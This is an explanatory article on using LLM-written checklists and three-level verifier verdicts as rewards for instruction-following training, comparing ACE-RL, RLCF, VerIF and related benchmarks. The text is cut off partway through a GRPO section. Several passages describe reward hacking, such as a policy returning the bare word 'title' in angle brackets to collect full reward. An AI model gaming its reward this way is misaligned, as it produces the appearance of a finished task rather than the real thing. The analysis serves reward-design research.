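# Graded checklist verdicts from LLM verifiers as rewards for instruction following

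## Why instruction following is hard to reward, and what a checklist does

Checklist rewards train language models to follow instructions. One language model turns each instruction into a list of requirements, another grades a response against each requirement, and the average grade becomes the training reward. In the three-level version, each requirement is graded as fully met, partially met or not met. Researchers took the idea from language model evaluation and began training with it in 2025, because much of what people ask of a model can't be checked by a simple program.

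Suppose a user wants a letter to the city council supporting a new bus route. The letter must meet four constraints: have at most 200 words, keep a formal tone, argue the case persuasively, and end with the exact words "Thank you for your consideration." A short program can count the words and compare the last line with the required phrase, but it can't tell whether the letter is formal, let alone persuasive.

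In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several letters for the same request. Each letter receives a numerical score, called the reward, and the training procedure makes the policy more likely to write letters like the high-scoring ones and less likely to write letters like the low-scoring ones. A common procedure, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. The user's actual satisfaction is not part of the calculation, so the policy learns to write whatever scores well, even when the score is wrong.

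The verifier is the language model that produces the grades used to compute the reward. A judge is a language model that evaluates answers or grades but isn't used to reward the policy.

### Rules, preferences and overall scores

The most reliable reward covers only what a program can check. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a widely used benchmark built on that principle. Its 541 prompts draw on 25 types of verifiable instruction, such as word counts, required and forbidden keywords, all-lowercase text, JSON output and no commas. The 25 types include both of the letter's programmable constraints. When the benchmark came out, OpenAI's GPT-4 met 83.57% of the individual instructions but met every instruction in only 76.89% of the prompts.

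Even a required closing phrase can be hard for a program to check. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If a model writes those exact words in bold, the asterisks that mark the bold type break the match and the check fails. IFEval therefore adds a looser score, which repeats each check with the bold markers, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these removed. The response passes if any of the eight versions, including the original, passes. This fixes the email example, but it can also pass responses that break an instruction. For example, a letter that exceeds its word limit may pass once its first line is removed.

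The benchmark does not cover tone. Zhou and colleagues use "write with a funny tone" as an example of an instruction with no clear standard, and the standard for a formal tone is not much clearer. A reward made only of such programs would therefore cover half of the bus letter, and a policy can satisfy that half very easily. *IFDecorator* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a request for a blog post title in double angle brackets. The program checks for the brackets, so a policy can return the bare word "title" between them and collect full reward. This is reward hacking, in which the measured reward goes up while the quality it stands for stalls or falls. To counter it, *IFDecorator* keeps programs for format and length, uses a language model for style and coherence, and adds a separate check on whether the response does what the user wanted.

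IFEval has also become much less useful for telling strong models apart. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a project at Meta, describes it as saturated by frontier models. Llama 4 Maverick, the model that project set out to improve, averaged 89.9 on IFEval before the project's training began. IFBench, a newer and harder test, has 58 constraint types (*Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, 2026). IFEval is still useful for research on verifiers because its programs provide correct answers to compare with a language model's grades. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) uses IFEval-style constraints for this purpose.

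At the other extreme, a reward model trained on preferences scores everything about a response at once. People (or a strong language model) mark the better of two responses, and the reward model learns to predict their choices and give any new response a number. Formality and persuasiveness can influence that number because they influenced the people. He and colleagues object that the approach needs a vast amount of preference data, that nobody can interpret the score, and that policies readily exploit it.

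Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), who train models to write long texts with a method called *ACE-RL*, add an objection more specific to instructions. They argue that preference rewards capture general qualities such as relevance, coherence and helpfulness. If a user asks for a 3,000-word novel about a struggling young couple with an ending in the style of O. Henry, a fluent, coherent story with no ironic twist doesn't meet the request, but it still has most of the general qualities of good writing. Similarly, a reward model might well prefer a warm and vivid 300-word letter about the bus route to a dry one that keeps to the word limit.

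The evidence on reward models is mixed. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) reports that Skywork, a leading reward model, gave scores of 33.1 and 8.0 to two responses to a request for a sentence with the word "dense". Both sentences were grammatical and used the word, so nothing in the instruction explains the gap. But that is one hand-picked example, and on RewardBench, a test of how well a scorer predicts which of two responses is better, Skywork beat checklist scores by 89.9 to 80.7 in the difficult chat category. Reward models are good at predicting what people generally like, but that is a poor guide to whether a response meets a particular user's constraints.

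Holistic grading asks a language model for one judgment of the whole response. It needs no preference data, and the grader reads the instruction itself. The grader must also decide, afresh each time, which aspects matter and how much. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* includes a request to translate a greeting into Spanish. The holistic grader gave 100 out of 100 to a correct translation, and 100 to a garbled string with scraps of English and Chinese in it. The same model, working through a checklist of two questions, gave 95.2 and 0. (The program attached to that checklist passed the garbled string too, so the rules were no help here.)

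Holistic scores also tend to bunch together. Chen and colleagues found that rewards for responses to the same prompt varied much less under holistic grading than under a checklist. This matters because GRPO learns from the differences among those rewards. A wide spread doesn't prove that the scores are accurate, though, since random errors also spread them. Dash and colleagues point out that if the holistic grader answers only pass or fail, a letter that meets three of its four constraints gets the same zero as one that meets none.

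### From a test score to a reward

Checklist scoring began as a way to evaluate models. In *InFoBench*, Qin, Song and colleagues (2024) observed that human evaluators find it hard to agree when a response meets an instruction only in part, so they split each instruction into pieces that are easy to decide. InFoBench contains 500 instructions and 2,250 yes/no questions. For example, a request for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, half positive and half negative, with a fixed opening for each and a two-sentence summary at the end, becomes eight questions. The benchmark also covers softer constraints like those in the bus letter, since one of its five categories is style, which includes formal and persuasive writing.

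The score is the share of requirements met, which Qin and colleagues call the Decomposed Requirements Following Ratio:

$$\text{DRFR} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} r_{i,j}}{\sum_i m_i}$$

Here $m_i$ is the number of requirements in instruction $i$, and $r_{i,j}$ is 1 if the response meets requirement $j$ and 0 if it does not. The ratio pools all requirements across the benchmark, so instructions with more requirements count more. A model that meets 3 of 3 requirements on one instruction and 4 of 8 on another scores 7/11, or about 0.64, whereas the mean of the two ratios would be 0.75. Training requires a reward for each response, so it uses the separate ratios.

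To test the metric, three experts gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5 and then answered the yes/no questions about it. Qin and colleagues chose this order so that the questions could not influence the overall scores. The experts agreed more often on the questions than on the overall scores, especially for the harder instructions, which average 6.29 requirements, compared with 2.74 for the easy ones. Some of the extra agreement may have arisen because the experts had already assessed each response once before they answered the questions.

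In July 2025, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* introduced Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback (RLCF), which applies the idea to training. The verifier, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, gives each item a score between 0 and 100, and the method averages 25 such scores to reduce noise. If a program can check an item exactly, the method also averages in the program's result. The instructions for writing these programs reserve them for clear-cut checks. In one worked example, the language model has to judge whether a course plan includes two mid-term exams and a final, because a plan can express that in many ways. Items also have weights for importance, which makes the list a rubric, the usual word for a checklist whose items may have weights and may cover general quality as well as the instruction. RLCF also differs from the related three-level method in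 that it uses the scores to pick the better of two responses, then trains the policy on the pair.

ACE-RL (Chen and colleagues) followed in September 2025 and used the score itself as a reward. Its verifier rates each constraint as fully met (1), partially met (0.5) or not met (0), and the mean of these verdicts is the constraint reward. Suppose a letter about the bus route keeps to 200 words and ends with the right phrase, but slips into slang once and offers no argument. Its verdicts are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0, so its constraint reward is 0.625. This is partial credit, meaning any reward above zero for a response that does not meet every constraint. The letter would get zero under a reward given only for strict success, which means meeting every constraint.

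The middle grade restores the partial credit that InFoBench deliberately removed. Under Qin and colleagues' rules, the answer to that question is no if even one hotel review has two sentences. A three-level verifier can instead mark the requirement as partially met, which gives the policy more to learn from but adds a boundary between grades that the verifier can misjudge.

### Where the checklists come from

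Paying people to write tens of thousands of checklists would be too expensive, so language models write them. Chen and colleagues start with WildChat, a collection of about a million real conversations between people and ChatGPT. They remove duplicates and then use Qwen3-235B-A22B, a large open-weight model, to select the instructions that call for a long answer. The model assesses whether the instruction is complete, how deep and broad the answer must be, and whether it needs formal sections or research, then estimates whether a response would exceed 2,000 words. For example, it keeps a request for a research paper on renewable energy but removes a question about the first president of the United States.

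The same model then writes the checklist. It is prompted to analyze the instruction briefly and then list questions, typically between two and eight. Each question must suit a three-level answer, use precise language close to the user's own, and address a single aspect of the response. The full list should cover everything critical without repetition. Another prompt is used to predict a suitable length from the instruction and its checklist. ACE-RL scores length with a formula instead of a verdict. The formula doesn't penalize deviations of up to 20%, so a 230-word letter would lose no reward against a 200-word target. The process yields 32,000 instructions with an average of 5.48 constraints each.

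Some of those constraints appear nowhere in the instruction. Chen and colleagues tell the model to extract both explicit requirements and implicit ones, which a sensible user would expect without asking. For the bus letter, an implicit constraint might be that the letter names the route and says what the council should do. In their own example, a user wants a plan for a home storage server built from a mixed lot of disks, and says which disks should hold the operating system. The checklist covers that requirement and also includes an item on whether the response explains its design decisions clearly, which the user never mentioned. The boundary between explicit and implicit is blurry even in this example, since the paper presents room for future expansion as an implicit constraint although the user's full message mentions it.

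Dash and colleagues give their generator, DeepSeek-R1, nearly the opposite instruction. It must leave out any question that is not absolutely essential to a correct response, even if answering yes to it would suggest a better response. The two policies suit different prompts. Those in *Soft-SVeRL* consist of explicit, IFEval-style constraints, so an extra question can only add noise. A request to explore a fictional world has hardly any explicit constraints, and a checklist limited to those would measure almost nothing about the quality of the answer.

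*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* defines a requirement as any aspect of an instruction that, if absent from a response, makes the response fail. To find these requirements, its method, RLCF, first has four small models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) answer the instruction. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct is then given these answers, both good and bad, and lists every way they could fail, with a weight from 0 to 100 for each item. This process produced checklists for 130,000 WildChat instructions.

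They compared these candidate-based lists with lists from a model that saw only the instruction. When they graded lists for 50 easy InFoBench instructions by hand, the candidate-based lists scored 90 against 68 for keeping to one requirement per item, and were preferred 56% of the time against 38%. GPT-4o, grading lists for all 500 instructions, also preferred the candidate-based ones, by 51.2% to 40.6%. The candidate-based lists scored higher on comprehensiveness in the hand grading (82 against 74) but slightly lower in GPT-4o's (64.8 against 69.2). There is therefore a good case that showing the generator real answers helps it separate requirements, but it is unsettled whether doing so makes the lists more complete.

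Meta's training method, Rubric-based Instruction-Following Learning (RIFL), starts with rubrics written by human experts. He et al. bought several thousand of them and trained Llama 4 Maverick to write similar ones. One of the expert rubrics, for a conversation about hikes in the Ozarks, requires five to eight hikes, sorted from shortest to longest, with times in a fixed format. It also requires that two trails from the previous answer be replaced with new ones, which makes sense only to someone who has read the earlier conversation.

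A language model matched the generator's items with the experts' items on rubrics held back from training. Precision is the share of generated items that the expert also wrote, and recall is the share of the expert's items that the generator found. The F1 score, which combines the two, rose from 0.639 to 0.790. If precision and recall are about equal at the higher score, roughly one generated item in five is not in the expert's list, and the generator misses about one expert item in five. Some of these mismatches may be harmless, since two experts would not write identical lists.

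### How a checklist goes wrong

Dash and colleagues name four common faults and illustrate two of them with a request for exactly three bullet points about Paris that avoid the word "travel".

A checklist item can combine two requirements, as in "Does the response mention Paris and use three bullet points?" A yes/no verifier must answer no both for four good bullet points about Paris and for a blank page. A three-level verifier can mark the first response as partially meeting the item, but the half point does not show which requirement failed. RLCF adds a combined item to every checklist, at the maximum weight, which requires that the response stay on topic and that its tone suit the context. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* asks for single-aspect items because they are easier to check, and because false credit (credit for a constraint the response does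 not meet) often harms reinforcement learning more than credit wrongly withheld.

Needlessly splitting a requirement into several items gives it more weight, even if nobody intended that. If the bus letter's checklist had separate items for the closing phrase's presence, exact wording and position at the end, the list would have six items and the closing phrase would control half the reward. A letter with no argument would then score 5/6 instead of 3/4. Repeating a requirement has the same effect. In the checklist Chen and colleagues print for the storage server, the first two questions are whether the smallest disks and the slow disks each have their own pool, and the seventh is whether slower or smaller disks are kept apart from the main storage. A design that passes the first two will nearly always pass the seventh, so two decisions the user had already made control three eighths of the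 constraint reward.

Invented requirements are harder to identify. For the Paris request, "Is the response engaging?" is clearly an addition. Another instruction in Chen and colleagues' data is to explore the setting of a fictional theocracy whose citizens wear collars from birth. Its checklist requires insight into tensions such as freedom against security or faith against control. The user may have wanted this, or the generator may have invented it, and an automatic pipeline cannot check with the user.

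The same instruction shows how a checklist can miss a requirement. The user writes "Do not write a story yet." The generator mentions this ban in its analysis, but none of the five questions it then writes covers it. A response that told a story anyway could earn full marks on all five if the story included enough detail about the society.

The storage server checklist has a less visible gap. The user lists eighteen disks but has seventeen drive bays, so at least one disk must be left out or go somewhere else. None of the eight questions covers whether the design fits. The user also invites the model to reply with a short questionnaire if it needs more information, but a response that did so would fail nearly every item. A better verifier cannot fix either problem, because the checklist would still contain the wrong questions. Dash and colleagues found that better checklists produced better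 policies even with the same verifier, and a policy can learn during training to neglect whatever its checklists leave out.

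## How the verifier grades each constraint as fully, partially or not met

The reward depends on how the verifier applies the checklist. In ACE-RL the verifier is Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open-weight model, which grades every response the policy writes during training. In the example from the previous section, the bus letter keeps to 200 words and ends with the right phrase, but it uses slang once and offers no argument.

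Chen and colleagues' prompt tells the verifier that it is a meticulous quality analyst, then gives it the user's instruction, the letter and the whole checklist. For each question, the verifier must copy out the question, then write a short analysis that points to specific parts of the letter and the instruction, then give one of the three grades between a pair of answer tags. On the question about tone, the verifier might quote the phrase "a total no-brainer", note that the rest of the letter is formal, and write "Partially Met" between the tags.

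The order matters because a language model writes from left to right, and each word can depend only on what comes before it. If the analysis comes first, finding the slang can influence the grade. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, a benchmark for AI systems that write long research reports, used the opposite order. Their judges return the verdict first and the reasoning and supporting quotations after it, so the written reasoning can only defend a decision the judge has already made. (Many recent models also reason before they begin the reply, which makes the order less important.)

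The training code then needs only the text between the tags, which it converts to scores and averages to get this letter's 0.625.

The sample layout in the prompt contains a copying mistake. Under "Question 2", it repeats the instruction to insert the first question from the checklist. A capable model will probably infer what was meant, but one that followed the layout literally would grade the first constraint twice. The paper's definition of the reward also has no rule for a reply with a missing or garbled grade, and the choice of rule can change the reward a lot. Suppose the verifier omits the tags around its last verdict, the "Not Met" for the missing argument. The letter still gets 0.625 if the code counts a missing grade as 0, but it gets 0.83 if the code drops the item and averages the other three.

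### Two definitions of "partially met"

Chen and colleagues define the three grades differently in the paper's main text and in the prompt.

| Grade | Main text | Verifier's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fully met | Completely satisfies the constraint | Completely and excellently satisfies it |
| Partially met | Addresses it to some extent, but is incomplete or has minor errors | Partially satisfies it, with noticeable strengths but also significant areas for improvement |
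| Not met | Fails to address it | Completely fails to satisfy it |

The verifier is not given the paper's main text, so only the prompt affects training. The main text matters to readers trying to interpret a score of 0.5. The model that writes the checklists gets the same three definitions as the verifier, so at least those two use the same scale.

One slang phrase in an otherwise formal letter is a minor error, so under the main text's definitions the letter partially meets the constraint on tone and gets 0.5. The letter fits none of the prompt's definitions, because its tone isn't excellent throughout but one phrase is hardly a significant area for improvement. The verifier therefore has to interpret one of those definitions loosely. If it chooses the top grade, the verdict on tone becomes 1 and the constraint reward for the whole letter rises from 0.625 to 0.75.

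The prompt's definitions also leave a gap between the middle and bottom grades. Suppose the letter's entire case for the route is the sentence "This bus would help many people." Under the main text's definition, this partially meets the persuasion constraint because it addresses the constraint to some extent but is incomplete. But the sentence has none of the noticeable strengths that the prompt requires for the middle grade, and it isn't quite the complete failure required for the bottom grade. A strict verifier would give it 0 and a lenient one 0.5.

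The prompt describes an excellent response, a mixed one and a complete failure, and leaves the verifier to judge responses that fall between these descriptions. Many responses from a partly trained policy will fall there, and the prompt contains no graded examples that might settle such cases.

### One call for the whole list

The paper's formula for a verdict is

$$s(\hat{y}, c_i) = f_{\text{LLM}}(T, \textit{Inst}, \hat{y}, c_i) \in \{0, 0.5, 1\}$$

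where $\hat{y}$ is the response, $c_i$ is one constraint, $T$ is the prompt template and *Inst* is the user's instruction. Read literally, the verifier gets one constraint at a time and knows nothing about the others. The prompt, however, contains the full checklist and asks for all the verdicts in one reply.

When the verifier grades the whole list in one reply, its earlier analyses can influence later verdicts. A favorable analysis of the letter's word count and closing phrase may lead it to grade the tone more leniently. Psychologists call this the halo effect in human raters. Seeing the whole list can also help, because the verifier is less likely to penalize the same fault under two constraints. If each constraint is graded in a separate call, their order can't affect the verdicts, and a garbled reply loses one verdict instead of all of them.

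Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested three language model judges on 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, both judging each criterion separately and judging the whole rubric at once. They made separate judgments their standard setup, citing the research on halo effects. Switching to whole rubrics changed the numbers but none of their main conclusions. This is only mild reassurance for ACE-RL, because they mainly studied whether cheap classifiers can replace language model judges, and a halo effect could be present without changing the answer.

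Grading all of a response's constraints in a single call costs less than grading each one separately. ACE-RL trains with a batch size of 64 and samples 32 responses to each instruction, which makes 2,048 responses per training step if the batch size counts instructions. With an average of 5.48 constraints per instruction, separate grading would take about 11,200 calls per step instead of 2,048. However, Rao and Callison-Burch note that separate grading raises the cost by far less than it raises the number of requests.

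### Why half a point

The three grades have a clear order, from not met to partially met to fully met. Scoring them 0, 0.5 and 1 also assumes that the two steps are equally large. Chen and colleagues offer no evidence for this, and it is hard to say what would count as evidence, since the size of each step depends on how much a user minds a partially met constraint.

The value $m$ given to a partial grade affects which responses the policy learns to prefer. For example, two letters might both keep to the word limit and end with the right phrase. The first is formal throughout but makes no argument, so it scores $3/4$. The second has a slip in tone and a thin argument, so it partially meets both remaining constraints and scores $(2 + 2m)/4$. The two letters tie at 0.75 when $m = 0.5$, but the second scores only 0.65 when $m = 0.3$ and 0.85 when $m = 0.7$. Raising $m$ therefore pushes the policy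 away from fully meeting some constraints while missing others, and towards at least partially meeting all of them.

The two definitions of the middle grade suggest different values for $m$. A response that is complete except for minor errors seems to deserve more than half a point, whereas one with significant areas for improvement might deserve less. Setting $m$ to 0 gives the same scores as a strict yes/no scale, and setting it to 1 gives the same scores as a lenient one.

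### Other ways to grade an item

Dash and colleagues use no middle grade. Their verifier gets the instruction, the response and a single checklist question, and must output only "yes" or "no", though the verifier models can still reason at length before they answer. Any finer distinction has to come from the checklist, which often works. One question on ACE-RL's storage server checklist is whether the design uses the two smallest disks in a mirrored pool for the boot device. A design that uses the right disks without mirroring them would probably be partially met. Two separate yes/no questions, one about the disks and one about the mirroring, would give the same half credit and show which half was missing, but they would also double the boot device's weight in the reward. A formal tone is much harder to split into yes/no questions.

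A single yes or no can also be a fluke, because a language model that samples its words may answer the same question differently on another attempt. Dash and colleagues therefore set out a version with repeated votes. The verifier answers $J$ times, and the item passes if the share of yes votes reaches a threshold $\tau$:

$$\hat{p}_k = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} d_{kj}, \qquad \text{verdict}_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{p}_k \geq \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

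Here $d_{kj}$ is 1 if vote $j$ on item $k$ is yes and 0 if it is no. The main experiments use a separate verifier model and a single vote per item ($J = 1$). When the policy grades its own responses, $J$ is 3 or 8 and the threshold is 0.75.

That threshold is stricter for three votes than it looks. Two out of three is only 0.67, so all three votes have to be yes, while with eight votes six are enough. Suppose that each vote is yes 90% of the time when the response meets the constraint and 30% of the time when it doesn't, and that the votes are independent:

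| Votes | Yes votes needed | Passes when the constraint is met | Passes when it is not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 90% | 30% |
| 3 | 3 | 73% | 3% |
| 8 | 6 | 96% | 1% |

Three votes nearly eliminate false credit but wrongly reject about a quarter of good responses. Eight votes reduce both errors. The gain is smaller in practice because votes from the same model aren't independent, and the same misreading of the question may recur in all eight.

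The share of yes votes measures how certain the verifier is, not how much partial credit a response deserves. If five of eight votes rate the slangy letter as formal, the verifier is uncertain. A half-finished letter can get eight no votes, and a badly worded question can split the vote on a perfect letter.

RLCF, the method in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, uses a much finer scale, scoring each item from 0 to 100. It samples 25 scores per item, which makes grading the slowest part of the pipeline. It takes their mean instead of the most common score, so if the samples are split between 60 and 80, the result is about 70. Fine scores suit RLCF because it chooses the better of two responses and keeps only the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item. On a yes/no scale, every difference on an item would be either 0 or 100, and there would be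 no good way to rank the pairs.

RLCF averages the verifier's score with a program's result where it can, so the two count equally even when the program is almost certainly right and the verifier wrong. For example, if a letter runs to 230 words against a limit of 200, the program returns 0. If the verifier, which is bad at counting, gives 90, the item scores 45.

*VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving each constraint to only one checker. The paper calls a constraint hard if simple code can check it (e.g. length or keywords) and soft if checking it requires understanding the text (e.g. style). Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct writes a short Python program for each hard constraint in advance. During training, QwQ-32B, a model that reasons at length before it answers, checks the soft constraints.

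They had tested this division of labour before any training. Each method was given an instruction and two responses, and had to pick the response that followed the instruction better. (This test is also called IFBench, but it is different from the IFBench with 58 constraint types in the previous section.) Where the worse response broke only hard constraints, code was right 60.6% of the time and QwQ-32B 31.5%. Where it broke only soft ones, code was right 13.2% of the time and QwQ-32B 48.1%. The two combined reached 58.1% overall. Several of these figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, probably because a pass/fail check often gives both responses the same result and so picks neither.

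VerIF combines the results much more coarsely than a checklist average does. Code checks the hard constraints and returns 1 if the response meets all of them and 0 otherwise. QwQ-32B judges all the soft constraints at once and returns 1 or 0 by the same rule. The reward is the mean of these two scores, so it can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. ACE-RL uses the same three values for a single verdict, but here 0.5 means that the response met all the constraints of one type and broke at least one of the other. The instructions have 6.2 constraints on average, and a response that breaks one soft constraint gets the same reward as one that breaks four.

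This table compares how well each scheme distinguishes between four versions of the bus letter. The yes/no verifier is strict and marks the tone constraint as not met for a single slang phrase.

| Letter | Three-level verdicts | Yes/no verdicts | VerIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| One slang phrase, good argument | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Formal and persuasive, but 230 words | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| One slang phrase, no argument | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
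| Slang throughout, no argument | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

VerIF can't distinguish between any of these four letters. The yes/no checklist separates them into two groups, and adding the middle grade separates all four. The middle grade also rewards the policy for using less slang before it stops using slang completely.

VerIF nevertheless trains good policies, which suggests that verdicts can be coarse if they are accurate. It raised the share of IFEval prompts on which Peng and colleagues' starting model met every instruction from 68.4% to 84.5%. The share was 81.7% when QwQ-32B checked the hard constraints as well, and 76.9% when Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger model without the long reasoning, replaced QwQ-32B on the soft constraints. On CFBench, which tests a wider range of constraints, the same three setups scored much closer together, at 72, 70 and 71. Peng and colleagues also used IFEval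 to choose which version of each policy to keep, so the IFEval scores are probably slightly inflated.

They suspect that the larger model did badly because checking all the soft constraints in a single pass takes step-by-step reasoning. If so, this is relevant to ACE-RL, whose 8-billion-parameter verifier grades the whole list in one call. However, ACE-RL's prompt makes the verifier analyze each constraint separately before grading it.

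### Whether the middle grade is worth having

More levels only help if the verifier can tell them apart. The best evidence on this comes from ResearchRubrics, which evaluates finished systems and involves no training. Sharma and colleagues had nine experts and three LLM judges (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) grade 303 research reports from three commercial systems against rubrics, using a three-level scale (satisfied, partially satisfied, not satisfied). The judges' agreement with the experts was between 0.53 and 0.57 with three levels, and between 0.72 and 0.76 with two. Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping the scores distinguish between systems.

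The measure of agreement is called macro-F1. It starts with an F1 score for each grade, calculated from precision and recall as for the generated rubrics in the previous section, with the expert's grades as the standard:

$$F_1 = 2 \cdot \frac{\text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all the grades, so a rare grade counts as much as a common one.

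Macro-F1 scores for two grades and for three are not directly comparable, because random grading scores higher with two. If a judge assigned grades at random, at the same frequencies as the experts, its precision, recall and therefore F1 for each grade would equal that grade's frequency. The frequencies add up to 1, so its macro-F1 would be about 1/2 with two grades and 1/3 with three. Measured as a share of the distance from chance to perfect agreement, the two-level scores are roughly 43% to 52% and the three-level scores 29% to 35%, which is a smaller gap than between the raw scores.

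There is a bigger problem with the comparison. Sharma and colleagues never asked the judges for a yes/no verdict. They took the three-level verdicts and counted every "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". This removes all disagreements between those two grades, whatever the judge is like. The following invented figures for 100 criteria show how much difference this can make:

| | Judge: satisfied | Judge: partial | Judge: not satisfied |
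|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert: satisfied** | 36 | 11 | 3 |
| **Expert: partial** | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| **Expert: not satisfied** | 3 | 10 | 17 |

Macro-F1 for this table is 0.55. Merging partial with not satisfied raises it to 0.75, about the same jump Sharma and colleagues found, even though the verdicts themselves are the same. So their result shows that judges and experts often disagree about what is partial, but not that a judge would grade more accurately if it had only two options.

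Macro-F1 is also a harsh measure for a training reward because, when the expert's label is "not satisfied", it treats a verdict of "partial" as just as wrong as "satisfied". In the reward, the first is an error of 0.5 points and the second an error of 1. In the invented table, the average error per criterion is 0.23 points with three levels and 0.25 with two, even though the macro-F1 scores are far apart. With real data, either scale could have the smaller average error, but agreement on labels is a poor guide to the size of the errors in the reward.

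Some of the disagreement may come from the wording. In the prompt for these judges, a report missing important aspects is partially satisfied, and one missing key elements is not satisfied. That distinction seems very hard to apply consistently. Three-level agreement rose by about 3 points when Sharma and colleagues added short examples to the criteria, so clearer wording seems to help a little.

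Their claim about telling systems apart is better supported. The best system scored 0.677 with partial credit and 0.615 without, the second 0.664 and 0.597, and the third 0.566 and 0.487. The order is the same either way, and the gap between the top two is slightly wider without partial credit. However, these scores are averages over about a hundred tasks. GRPO has to tell apart individual responses to the same prompt, all written by the same policy, and a scale with fewer levels will produce more ties among them.

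A human annotator and a judge also disagreed over partly good answers in *AuthTrace* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of questions about the works of five Chinese writers. The judge scored whole answers from 0 to 3, and the annotator scored 200 of the same answers. Most of their disagreement was between a score of 1, for clear omissions, and a score of 2, for minor ones. Wu and colleagues call this boundary inherently subjective. It is close to the difference between ACE-RL's two definitions of partially met. The evidence is indirect because the scores are for whole answers and the human scores come from a single annotator.

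Reducing the AuthTrace scale to two levels would not remove this disagreement. Wu and colleagues count scores of 2 and 3 as correct and 0 and 1 as incorrect, which puts the boundary where people and judges disagree most, and the two still differ on 18% of answers. A three-level scale that grouped minor and clear omissions in the middle grade would avoid that dispute but would have others at its two boundaries. Having fewer boundaries helps only if people agree on which answers belong on each side of those that remain.

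None of these studies tests whether a two-level or a three-level scale trains the better policy. Chen and colleagues compare three-level checklist verdicts with holistic grading, which changes both the checklist and the scale. Dash and colleagues compare yes/no checklists with a holistic yes or no. Peng and colleagues and the paper on RLCF don't report training the same policy on the same checklists with both scales either. The simplest version of that experiment would keep ACE-RL's prompt and set the middle grade's value to 0 in one of the runs. A better one would also give the verifier a yes/no prompt, because a verifier with no middle option may pass some responses it would otherwise have called partial.

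## How the verdicts are averaged into a reward

Once the verifier has graded every constraint, ACE-RL averages the verdict scores, averages the result with a length score, and compares the final score with those of other responses to the same prompt. Each step discards some information about what was good or bad in a response, so the policy can't learn from that information.

### From verdicts to one number

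In symbols, the constraint reward is

$$R_C(\hat{y}) = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_N}{N}$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the response, $N$ is the number of constraints on its checklist, and $s_1$ to $s_N$ are its verdict scores. All constraints count equally.

The length reward takes two steps:

$$\delta = \frac{|L_{\hat{y}} - L_t|}{L_t}, \qquad R_L(\hat{y}) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \delta \leq \Delta \\ e^{-\alpha(\delta - \Delta)} & \text{if } \delta > \Delta \end{cases}$$

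$L_{\hat{y}}$ is the length of the response, $L_t$ is the target length, and $\delta$ is the difference between them as a share of the target. $\Delta$ is the largest deviation that does not reduce the reward, which Chen and colleagues set to 0.2. The decay factor $\alpha$, which they set to 0.5, controls how quickly the reward falls beyond $\Delta$.

The length reward falls slowly as the deviation $\delta$ from the target grows. A 300-word letter with a target of 200 words has $\delta = 0.5$ and a reward of 0.86. A letter of twice the target length gets 0.67, as does an empty reply, since both deviate by 100%. The formula needs a single target, but the prompt that sets it asks for a range, whose ends may be as much as 2,000 words apart, and the paper doesn't explain how a number is chosen from that range. The average target is 2,269 words, so the 20% tolerance is about 450 words. Choosing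 one end of a wide range instead of the middle could easily shift the target by more than that.

The total reward is the plain average of the two parts:

$$R(\hat{y}) = \frac{R_C(\hat{y}) + R_L(\hat{y})}{2}$$

Moving one verdict by one level, say from partially to fully met, changes the constraint reward by $0.5/N$. With the average of 5.48 constraints, that is about 0.09, which changes the total reward by about 0.05. One level changes the total by 0.125 on a checklist of two constraints and by 0.03 on a checklist of eight. Writing twice the target length lowers the total by 0.16. On an average checklist, the extra text would have to raise verdicts by about four levels to offset this, for example by turning two unmet constraints into fully met ones.

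### From the reward to the update

GRPO never uses the reward directly. The policy writes a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt (32 in ACE-RL), and each response gets an advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

$R_i$ is the total reward of response $i$, $\mu$ is the mean of the group's rewards, and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, which measures how widely they spread around the mean. A response that beats its group's average has a positive advantage, and one that falls short has a negative one. Training then adjusts the policy to increase

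$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(r_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big)$$

where $r_i$ is the probability of response $i$ under the adjusted policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. If $A_i$ is positive, the policy increases the sum by making the response more likely, and if $A_i$ is negative, by making it less likely. The clip removes any benefit from moving $r_i$ more than $\varepsilon$ away from 1 in the rewarded direction, which keeps each update small. GRPO usually also has a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, but Chen and colleagues leave it out.

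Four versions of the bus letter show what this does to the verdicts. Letter A is excellent. Letter B slips into slang once and has no argument. Letter C half-meets every requirement: it is slightly too long, gets one word of the closing phrase wrong, slips into slang once and has a thin argument. Letter D keeps to the word limit and ends correctly, but is slangy throughout and has no argument. All four are within 20% of the target length, so they get the same length reward of 1, which doesn't affect the advantages.

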